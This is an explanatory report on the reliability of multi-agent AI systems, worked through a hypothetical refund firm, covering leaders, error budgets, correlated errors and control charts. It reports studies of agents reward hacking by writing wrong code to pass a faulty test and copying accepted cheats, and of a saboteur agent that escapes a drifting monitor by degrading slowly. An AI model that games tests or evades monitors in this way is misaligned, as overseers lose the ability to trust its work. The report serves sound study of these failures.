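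Even the 84% figure is uncertain. The researchers assigned teams to arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the total gains. But they did not randomize testing or fixing. If some runs were more careful in general, those runs might both test more and produce a more cautious classifier, and the analysis would overstate the effect of testing.

### Agents that work for different people

Unlike the sepsis coders, who shared a task, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user while drawing on a shared resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs overnight, and all the jobs used one token budget that was too small for everyone. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. With Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another scored 30%, while a single agent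 acting for everyone scored 64%.

Many of the separate agents never acted on the jobs. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did so in groups of four, but only 10%, or fewer than two agents per group, did in groups of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own and instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good. Scores rose by 13 to 57 points. A leader that could only advise also helped, so in this setting having an agent decide seems to have mattered more than giving it special powers. Part of the gain may have come from the clear instructions the leader received, since the single agent acting for everyone was told only "Do your best for everyone."

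A leader was less useful in another setting, where four agents each wanted to get a software fix into a release before a deadline. Every fix had to pass checks on shared machines. In the hardest version, one machine was available for 105 minutes and the four fixes needed 130, so the best plan was to drop the least valuable fix. The results below are for that version, as a percentage of the best plan's value. A "cut" means the last fix in the order drops out at the start.

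| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all four users | 79 | 79 |
| Four agents | 65 | 55 |
| Four agents and a leader without guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Four agents with a priority order | 97 | 67 |
| Four agents with a priority order and a cut | 83 | 95 |
| Four agents, a leader and a priority order | 45 | 67 |
| Four agents, a leader, a priority order and a cut | 95 | 96 |

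A leader without guidance made things worse, possibly because the agents spent time consulting it while the machine sat idle, though the scores alone can't confirm this. Deciding which fixes mattered most and which one to give up did help, and a person could have made that decision in advance. Opus 5 did well with the priority order alone, while Sonnet 5 also needed one fix to be dropped. The difference between 83% and 97% may mean little, because the arrangements with a priority order had only four or five runs in each version.

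The remedies in the remaining two settings were more specific still. One setting was a clinic where every caller had an agent and urgent patients needed appointments that day. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents sometimes failed to book the patient in time. In 80% of those failures, some agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. Three instructions to every agent fixed most of these failures without a leader: not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, to act on news from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent handling all the calls.

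In the last setting, agents handled group bookings and shared food orders in which one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Agents often checked out before reading the message about it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with Opus 5. Of these, 47% succeeded when only a leader could check out, compared with 46% when agents simply tried again and 73% when software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

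### Central and distributed structures

These experiments bear on an old choice between a central structure, where one agent directs or checks the others, and a distributed one, where the agents coordinate among themselves. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five arrangements: a single agent, agents that worked separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that talked to one another, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same.

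No structure did best on every task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. This is a relative change, like a rise from 30% to about 54% of tasks solved. On web research, agents that talked to one another did 9.2% better. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fixed computing budget, because computation used for coordination leaves less for reasoning.

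They also found that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator that checked results before combining them. These figures measure errors in the record of the agents' work, so they don't mean that groups fail 17 times as often. If a single agent fails 10% of its tasks, a 17.2-fold increase would give an impossible failure rate of 172%.

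A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains why checking matters. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a task and make an error with probability *p*, and one surviving error spoils the result. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the chance of a bad result is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Suppose each of the refund firm's five steps goes wrong in 0.4% of requests. With no checking, about 2% of decisions are wrong, or 198 a day, close to the firm's present 200. Splitting the work into ten steps with the same error rate per step would raise that to 393. A coordinator that caught half the errors in the five-step version would reduce 198 to about 100. This assumes that errors are independent and that the coordinator is equally likely to catch any of them. If it runs on the same model as the other agents, it may misread an ambiguous rule exactly as they do.

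Central direction mattered less in Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, where prescribing teams or appointing a chief executive made little difference. The model had more effect on how the agents worked together. In groups of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, most of which were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on one another's code and still got their changes accepted. Keeping to one's own files avoids conflicting changes, but it also led the sepsis coders to overlook the classifier as a whole.

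A group can fail to use what its members know even when everyone gets to talk. Anthropic also asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on other models in only 17% to 36%.

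### Why leaders help in some groups

Some of the disagreement is about what the leader does. The sepsis team already had a central manager when it performed badly, but that manager divided the work and could not change the code. The safety lead's job was to test and repair the finished classifier. The chief executive in the game experiment handed out assignments, so its role was closer to the manager's. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the coordinators checked the work before it left the group. All of these structures are centralised, but only some make an agent answerable for the result.

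A leader also needs a way to tell whether the result is good. The safety lead could run the classifier on hundreds of patients whose outcomes were known and count the missed cases. No similar test existed for whether a game was fun. The models also had poor taste in games, so a chief executive running on the same model was unlikely to notice what the others had missed.

Whether a leader helps also depends on the cause of the failure. A leader that knows what to prioritise can supply a missing decision, as it did for the shared token budget, but it can't do much about a message that arrives after checkout. The peer-review results are harder to explain, because some of the checking agents were told to consider the whole system. However, they judged one module at a time and could only request changes to that module. Perhaps an agent that can only object to a part doesn't take responsibility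 for the whole, but none of the experiments isolates this effect.

The studies also measured different things. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded which side of a trade-off a team chose, Kim and colleagues counted the tasks it got right, and Paliskara and colleagues measured how well it divided something scarce. A structure could easily improve one of these and harm another. For cases where safety competes with cost, the strongest evidence here supports combining a safety lead with a document, since it comes from about 30 runs per arrangement and five models. It is weak evidence about groups whose main problem is a lack of skill.

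### A lead for the refund agents

A lead can help the refund firm detect fraud that is spread across many instances. Suppose a fraudster sends 80 claims of $60 each from different accounts, all for parcels to one address. If the claims are spread evenly over forty instances, each instance sees only two among its 250 requests, and neither looks unusual. The firm would lose $4,800. Telling every instance to watch for organised fraud would probably achieve little, because each one sees too few of the claims.

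The firm could instead appoint one agent to review the day's decisions together. Its instructions might make it responsible for the right customers getting the right amount, whichever step a mistake comes from. It would compare a sample of final decisions with the original order and delivery records, which would expose the intake agent's wrong dates. It would also look for patterns across instances, such as a shared address. It would need the power to hold a payment and to send a request back to any step. The other agents would get a short document setting out the firm's priorities, including what to do when catching fraud would mean delaying honest customers.

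A person at the firm remains accountable for the result, and has to tell the lead how many wrong decisions are too many.

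## Setting the standard of acceptable performance

An acceptance criterion turns part of the objective into something people can measure. For the refund agents, the firm has to decide what counts as a correct decision, which requests to check and how many decisions must be correct. It also has to decide whether a good average can make up for bad results on some types of request.

### What to measure, and over which cases

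The firm needs to count wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately, because the overall share of correct decisions doesn't show how many invalid requests were paid. If one request in ten is invalid, an agent that approves everything is right 90% of the time. At 10,000 requests a day, a group that is right 98% of the time makes 200 wrong decisions. If those are all approvals of invalid requests, the group pays a fifth of the 1,000 invalid requests it receives.

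The standard should also measure what the agents did rather than what they reported. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a test of 507 business tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a working database. Software then checks the final records, and an attempt passes only if they meet every condition. For a partial refund, the order must have the right status, the refund must exist, and no other customer's records may have changed. The agent can reach that state by any route. In most failed attempts, agents did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes they carried on as if the action had worked.

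The answer key can be wrong too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of which simulates airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26, and accuracy rose for every model. The team also reworded each task five times and found that many models were sensitive to the wording. The refund firm's test cases should therefore include "send my money back" as well as "I would like a refund".

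An average can hide a weak spot. Suppose the agents get 1% of ordinary requests wrong but 21% of requests for gifts and partial refunds, which make up 5% of the total. The overall error rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%

If a popular gift turns out to be faulty and the difficult requests grow to a quarter of the total, the error rate rises to 6% even though the agents haven't changed. A minimum standard for each kind of request would have exposed the problem earlier. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends testing a system against the worst plausible mix of conditions, because rare situations can account for most of the harm.

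Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would have an excellent average, so they treat safety as a separate constraint. In their customer service tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The refund firm might settle on these criteria:

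| What the firm measures | Over which cases | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | Random sample of all requests | At least 98% |
| Invalid claims paid | Random sample of invalid claims | At most 5% |
| Correct decisions in each group | Gifts, partial refunds, missing receipts | At least 95% |
| Another customer's data disclosed or changed | Every case | None |

### One success and repeated success

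An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail on the same request the next time. Researchers therefore distinguish the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, written pass@k, from the chance that all *k* tries succeed, written pass^k. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. In three tries, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time.

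The first measure suits work where someone can recognise a success and throw away the failures, as in OpenAI's search for a proof. The second suits refunds, since an agent that has paid the wrong person can't simply try again. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 tries at every task:

| Model | Success in one try | Success in all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
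| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 tries on almost half the tasks, because it solved some tasks every time and others rarely or never. If its chance of success had been the same 66.5% on every task, it would have done so on about 0.03% of them. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average, but Kimi-K3's failures were spread over many more tasks. A firm using GPT-6 Astra could find out which kinds of request fail and send those to people. This would be harder with Kimi-K3, which is more likely to fail at a kind of request it has handled well before.

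*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them consistently, inconsistently or never. A second try may succeed on a task the agent sometimes solves, provided something can detect the first failure, but a task it never solves needs a better model, tool or instruction.

Agents' accuracy has improved faster than their reliability. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found only small improvements in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But an agent that always fails gets a perfect score on their consistency measure, so it can't replace a measure of accuracy.

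The invented refund firm's 98% is ambitious by these standards. The best model on Li and colleagues' retail tasks, Kimi-K3, passed 82% of attempts. The tasks required an average of 4.4 actions each, and the simulated users revealed some facts only when asked. The firm can do better only if most of its requests are simpler.

### Dividing the standard among the steps

When a request passes through several steps, each step has to meet a higher standard than the whole. The firm can find that standard by running the earlier five-step calculation backwards. For equal steps with independent errors,

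0.98^(1/5) ≈ 0.996 and 0.99^(1/5) ≈ 0.998

A group that should decide 98% of requests correctly therefore needs each step to be right about 99.6% of the time, and one that should reach 99% needs about 99.8%. With 10,000 requests a day, each step can get about 40 wrong in the first case and 20 in the second.

The steps don't all need the same standard. Finding an order number is easier than detecting fraud, so the firm could divide a total error rate of 1% into 0.1% each for intake, identity and payment, 0.3% for policy and 0.4% for fraud. The sum of these rates is an upper limit on the group's error rate, even when the errors aren't independent. If every step failed on the same 40 difficult requests, the group would make 40 wrong decisions instead of nearly 200.

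The limit holds only if every wrong decision comes from a step that failed its own test. The agent that counted 30 days from the wrong date had been given that date and did its own step correctly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this and other kinds of failure arise. Six experts read 150 records of groups of agents at work and developed a list of 14 types of failure. They agreed closely on how to apply the list, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled 1,642 records from seven systems.

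| Group of failures | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design and specification | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

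An agent can repeat a step despite clear instructions, so the 44% of failures in the first row may not all have come from badly written objectives. The last row may understate the value of checking, because a good final check could also catch errors from the other two groups. When Cemri and colleagues improved existing systems, clearer roles raised success by up to 9.4 percentage points and better checks by up to 15.6. Even so, groups of agents often did little better than single agents.

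These systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the shares may be different now, but the same types of failure still occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later agents settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. The firm therefore needs a standard for the final decision as well as standards for single steps, and it can apply the standard for the final decision only by testing the assembled system.

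### Why a majority vote helps less than expected

A firm could also try to raise accuracy by having several agents decide each request and taking the majority. If three agents are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three agents are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the firm pays for three agents but gets the accuracy of one. If they effectively cast one shared vote in 39% of cases and vote independently in the rest, the majority is right 94.4% of the time.

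Language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

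Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

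Voting can't produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong, so the share of such questions limits the accuracy of the group. Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine that share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The estimate based on correlations between pairs was only about 2%.

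The same problem limits a second agent that checks the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if the errors are independent, and in up to 5% if they overlap completely. Buying the second model from another company is an obvious precaution, but it achieved little in their tests of 15 models. Using one method of reading the models' judgements, it reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly.

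The refund firm's forty instances share a model and a prompt, so their errors are likely to overlap even more. A vote among three of them could correct an occasional slip, such as a misread digit, but probably not a shared misreading of the 30-day rule. Software that compares each decision with the delivery record would be cheaper and would not share the model's mistake.

### How many cases a test needs

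If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent test cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 300. So if the agents handle 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, the firm can say with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1%. With one error, the firm needs about 475 cases to support the same claim, and with two errors about 630.

Good agents often fail this test. A group with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. To avoid rejecting such groups, a firm has to test more cases and allow a few errors.

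Stricter standards require many more test cases. Showing that a step is at least 99.8% reliable takes about 1,500 cases without an error at that step. Setting separate standards for separate groups also increases the work. The firm would have to examine about 3,000 requests to find 300 invalid claims by random sampling, so it makes more sense to look for invalid claims deliberately and test them separately.

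Running the same case again adds less evidence than running a new one. Li and colleagues recorded 10,140 attempts by Opus 5, 20 at each of 507 tasks. Their standard error of 1.9 percentage points is about what 610 independent attempts would give. Similarly, sending one refund request to all forty instances would show how consistently they treat it, but very little about how they treat other requests.

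Measuring consistency still requires repeated tries, and a handful is too few. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates the chance of *k* successes in a row as the share of all possible sets of *k* recorded tries that contain only successes. For an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 tries, the estimate for eight in a row is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. With nine successes, it would have been 20%. If the agent's true success rate is 80% and its tries are independent, the actual chance is 17%.

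### What to compare the agents with

Firms that replace clerks with agents naturally set the standard by comparing the two, which requires giving both the same requests and judging them by the same rules. But even when the error rates are equal, the risks differ, because people are less likely than agents to make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli found that panels of people were worth four to six independent votes on the tasks where panels of models were worth little more than two.

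Comparisons of average cost have the same weakness. Dai and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which teams of AI agents ran a simulated supply chain more cheaply than human teams. They compare this with a December 2025 recall of Waymo's driverless cars over a software fault that could cause the cars to pass stopped school buses. A car could have a better average record than human drivers and still have this fault.

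Comparing the group with a single agent shows whether dividing the work is worthwhile, but not whether the group's performance is acceptable, because a group can beat a single agent and still fall short. The test takes little effort, and the sepsis experiments show why a firm should run it.

An absolute limit suits severe harm better. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator's target is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An absolute limit also accounts for volume. If agents make refunds so easy that requests double, an unchanged error rate harms twice as many customers. But testing alone can't demonstrate a rate as low as aviation's, since that would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The refund firm has the same difficulty with its rule that no customer's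 data may ever reach a stranger, so it has to rely mainly on limiting what the agents can access.

### An error budget

For less serious errors, the firm can decide in advance how many it will accept over a period. Engineers who run online services call this an error budget. If a firm promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While some of the budget remains, developers can release new features. Once they have used it up, they release only repairs until the service is reliable again. Developers and operators agree on this rule in advance so that they don't have to argue about releases after every failure.

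With a standard of 98%, the refund firm can accept 6,000 wrong decisions among the 300,000 requests it receives in 30 days. Its agents already make about 200 errors a day, which uses up this whole budget and leaves no room for accidents. To meet the standard dependably, they should normally get perhaps 99% of decisions right, so that ordinary errors take up only 3,000 of the 6,000. If an ambiguous new rule then led the agents to wrongly refuse another 500 customers a day, the firm would have six days to find it before the budget ran out.

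The budget should cover only errors that the firm can fix at a modest cost. If disclosing a customer's address counted as one error in 6,000, the managers might treat it as no worse than a late refund.

The firm also has to estimate how much of the budget it has used, because most errors go unnoticed until someone checks. Checking ten randomly chosen decisions a day gives a sample of 300 a month. Agents with a 1% error rate would make about three errors in that sample, but agents with a 2% error rate would also make three or fewer about 15% of the time. With 50 checks a day, the expected numbers of errors would be 15 and 30, which are much easier to tell apart, but the checks would take a fifth of the three reviewers' time.

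## Deciding which deviations to tolerate

An error budget covers wrong decisions. Agents also reach correct decisions in ways people didn't expect, and the firm has to choose which of these deviations to accept. It may be pleased if an agent finds a missing order through the courier's tracking number. If the agent instead gets the same refund through by inventing a delivery date, the firm wouldn't want 39 other instances to do the same, even though the customer receives the right amount.

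### Four kinds of deviation

An agent can deviate in its result, its method, the resources it uses or the scope of what it touches.

| Deviation | Example to let pass | Example to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A refund two cents off | A refund $20 too high |
| Method | Finding an order by its tracking number | Inventing a delivery date |
| Resources | Eight searches instead of the usual three | Two hundred searches for one order |
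| Scope | Answering a question about another order | Changing that order's delivery address |

Tolerating a wide range of methods lets agents find better ways of working than people had thought of. If Anthropic had confined its 45 flaw-hunting agents to the main directories, they would have missed about half of what they found.

Tolerance also keeps small faults from halting the work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) divides an agent's rules into hard and soft ones. One violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may violate a soft rule if it recovers within a set window. Suppose each of the refund firm's five steps has a 5% chance of a harmless slip, such as a missing note. If every slip stopped the request, about 2,260 requests a day would stop, but the three reviewers can handle only 240. Letting the agent add the note makes more sense. Dai and colleagues recommend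 logging such repairs and treating repeated ones as a warning, since an agent that keeps needing the same correction probably has a deeper problem.

A narrow tolerance is easiest to justify when nobody can undo the harm. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) points out that a limit that is too tight blocks a legitimate action, which a person can later approve, whereas one that is too loose may let money or private data leave for good. It also argues that a system should never relax its own limits after a violation, because an attacker could provoke violations until the limit was loose enough to exploit. This objection doesn't apply to the recovery in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, where the agent corrects its behaviour and the limit stays in place.

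### How a control chart works

Some variation means nothing. An instance that approves 225 of its 250 requests today may approve 219 tomorrow without any fault. Factories use control charts to separate this ordinary variation from changes that deserve an investigation. For the refund firm, the steps would be:

1. Choose a measure and record it while the work is going well. Suppose each instance approves an average of 225 requests a day, or 90%.
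2. Calculate the standard deviation, σ, which describes how far the daily counts typically fall from the average. If the requests are independent, σ = √(250 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.7.
3. Draw a centre line at 225 and a control limit three standard deviations away on each side, at about 211 and 239.
4. Plot each day's count, and look for a cause when a point falls outside the limits.

If the counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a stable process produces a point outside these limits 0.27% of the time. With one point a day, that is about one false alarm a year. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the usual level of risk arbitrary and leaves the choice to managers. It also advises looking for patterns inside the limits. If 25 points in a row fall above the centre line and the next five fall below it, something has probably changed.

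False alarms multiply with the number of charts. If the firm keeps one chart for each of its forty instances, and they vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁴⁰ ≈ 10%

False alarms also multiply with the number of measurements. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that takes 30 sets of measurements an hour. At that rate, a chart with three-sigma limits would give a false alarm about every 12 hours of production. The charts also signalled far more often than the factory's own rules stopped the line. If the refund firm plotted every instance hourly, it could expect two or three false alarms a day. Limits at about four standard deviations would bring the daily risk for all forty charts back to 0.27%, but an instance could then approve 243 requests without raising an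 alarm.

Rare errors need different limits because their counts don't follow a normal distribution. In NIST's example, the count averages 0.8 and the upper three-sigma limit is 3.48. Chance alone produces counts of four or more in 0.9% of samples, several times as often as a normal distribution would exceed its upper limit. The lower limit is zero, and a count can't fall below that, so the chart can't signal an improvement.

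### Limits in a published system

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a system in which agents with different owners work under rules recorded on a blockchain. The system stores its tolerances as numbers that people can change, within a permitted range:

| Parameter | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation in an agent's reasoning | 2σ | 1σ to 5σ |
| Tool calls per agent on one task | 40 | 5 to 200 |
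| Messages between agents on one task | 120 | 10 to 500 |
| Difference between numerical outputs | 5% of the mean | 1% to 50% |

Ruan and Zhang used pilot runs to set the limit on tool calls. An agent made at most 32 calls in 99% of legitimate cases, and they added a quarter to get 40. They set the limit on messages the same way, starting from 94 messages. A firm could copy this method, provided its pilot includes difficult cases. The two-sigma threshold follows a statistical convention and implies false alarms in 2.28% of normal cases. That may be acceptable for one agent, but forty independent agents would produce at least one false alarm in 60% of rounds. Ruan and Zhang describe all the defaults as provisional.

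Agents can't change these limits themselves. A person has to sign each change and give a reason, and some limits stay locked while a task is running.

### When normal behaviour changes

A control chart needs a baseline, but agents that learn change their behaviour. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions, some with answers that changed over time. With a baseline fixed early in the run, the chart raised repeated alarms even though the agents were only learning the new answers. Using a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps removed most of these alarms.

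Then they made one agent a saboteur that gave a planted reply to other agents' questions increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The chart with the moving baseline detected the saboteur when it reached that rate within 10 steps. When the increase took 800 steps, the baseline drifted along with it and the chart mostly stayed within its limits, even though the other agents became less accurate. Helm and colleagues also proved that a moving baseline can detect a lasting change only until its window contains only data from after the change. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow saboteur.

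Slow drift could cause the same problem without a saboteur. If an instance's approval rate rose by 0.02 percentage points a day, a chart based on the past 30 days would be hardly more likely to raise an alarm than if the rate were stable. After a year the rate would have risen from 90% to 97.3%. The firm can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline and having a person reset it after a known change, such as a new refund policy. Someone then has to judge whether each change is legitimate, whereas the moving baseline adjusted automatically.

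### Why limits on each agent don't limit the group

Suppose the firm lets each instance give away up to $100 a day outside its policy, for example to a loyal customer who is one day late. Forty instances can then give away $4,000 a day without any exceeding its limit.

The likely range of the total depends on whether the instances make the same choices. Say each of forty instances gives away $40 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $15, so the total averages $1,600. If the amounts vary independently, high and low ones mostly cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of about $95 and will rarely exceed $1,900. If the amounts all rise and fall together, the standard deviation is $600, and the total could reach $3,400 on a day when each instance gives away $85.

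A chart of the group's total can reveal small changes that the instances share. If a new prompt raised every instance's approvals from 225 to 230, each would stay well within its limits of 211 and 239, but the group's approvals would rise from 9,000 to 9,200, far above its upper limit of 9,090. The firm still needs a chart for each instance, because if a single instance approved all 250 of its requests, the group's total would rise only to 9,025. The limit of 9,090 assumes that requests are independent, but a faulty product can change the requests that all forty instances receive, so the firm should calculate the group's limits from past totals.

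A shared allowance, such as $1,000 a day for all forty instances, would cap total spending directly. Software would have to enforce it, because agents may ignore a budget stated only in a prompt (*Agent Contracts*, 2026). Each instance might also rush to spend the money before the others did.

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents set up programs that asked for a place in the queue 30 times a second. In the run with 2.4 million requests, the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Forty agents asking at that rate would send 2.4 million requests in 33 minutes. Asking often helps one agent if the others ask rarely, but not when they all do it. A sensible way to set a limit would be to divide the number of requests the queue can process among the agents.

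Anthropic attributes such failures to the similarity of its agents. In a repeated game where players can cooperate or betray one another, all the agents chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and run on different models. The refund firm runs forty identical instances, so it can't count on that variety.

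Delays can also turn reasonable individual choices into a large deviation for the group. Dai and colleagues cite the bullwhip effect in supply chains, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. Each firm may be responding sensibly to information that arrives late.

### Robots that fail only partly

A tolerance for faulty members has to depend on the kind of fault as well as the number of failures, as research on robot swarms shows. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined a swarm that stays together by radio while it moves towards a beacon and surrounds it. The paper considered how six possible faults in a robot would affect five of the swarm's behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect.

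A complete breakdown was the least serious fault, because the other robots simply go around a dead robot. If a robot's motors fail but its radio still works, the others try to stay connected to it, so it can hold the whole swarm in place.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured a similar effect in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten real robots that stayed together by infrared signals. They disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind, repeating each case ten times.

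| Failed robots | Average time to leave them behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead | 387 seconds |
| Two dead | 453 seconds |
| One with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two with failed motors | 1,279 seconds |

When two robots' motors failed, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

More robots didn't necessarily make the swarm more reliable either. Bjerknes and Winfield reasoned that a larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to escape a failed robot grows in proportion to the number of robots. At about 88 seconds per robot, forty robots need 59 minutes. If each robot fails once in eight hours on average, between four and five of the forty will fail during that time. They assumed that the swarm can cope if no more than 10% fail, which means four robots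 here, so its reliability falls to about 0.5. This estimate extrapolates from ten robots and treats every failure as the worst kind. If each robot failed once a day instead, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would grow from about 20 robots to 70.

A similar problem could arise at the refund firm, although language-model agents can't physically anchor one another. If an instance crashes, the other 39 can share its 250 requests, taking on six or seven extra each. An instance that loses its connection to the payment system but keeps claiming requests could leave 225 customers waiting for their money. The firm should therefore tolerate a crash more readily than a partial failure.

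### Cheating that spreads after one acceptance

Other agents can also copy a deviation. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

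Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence that only the teams were given, in which they were told that the system would accept any submission that passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

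Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, a single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so choosing a particular developer's model may not be a dependable safeguard.

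Most agents still copied the cheat when Vaid kept the code the same but labelled it rejected. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

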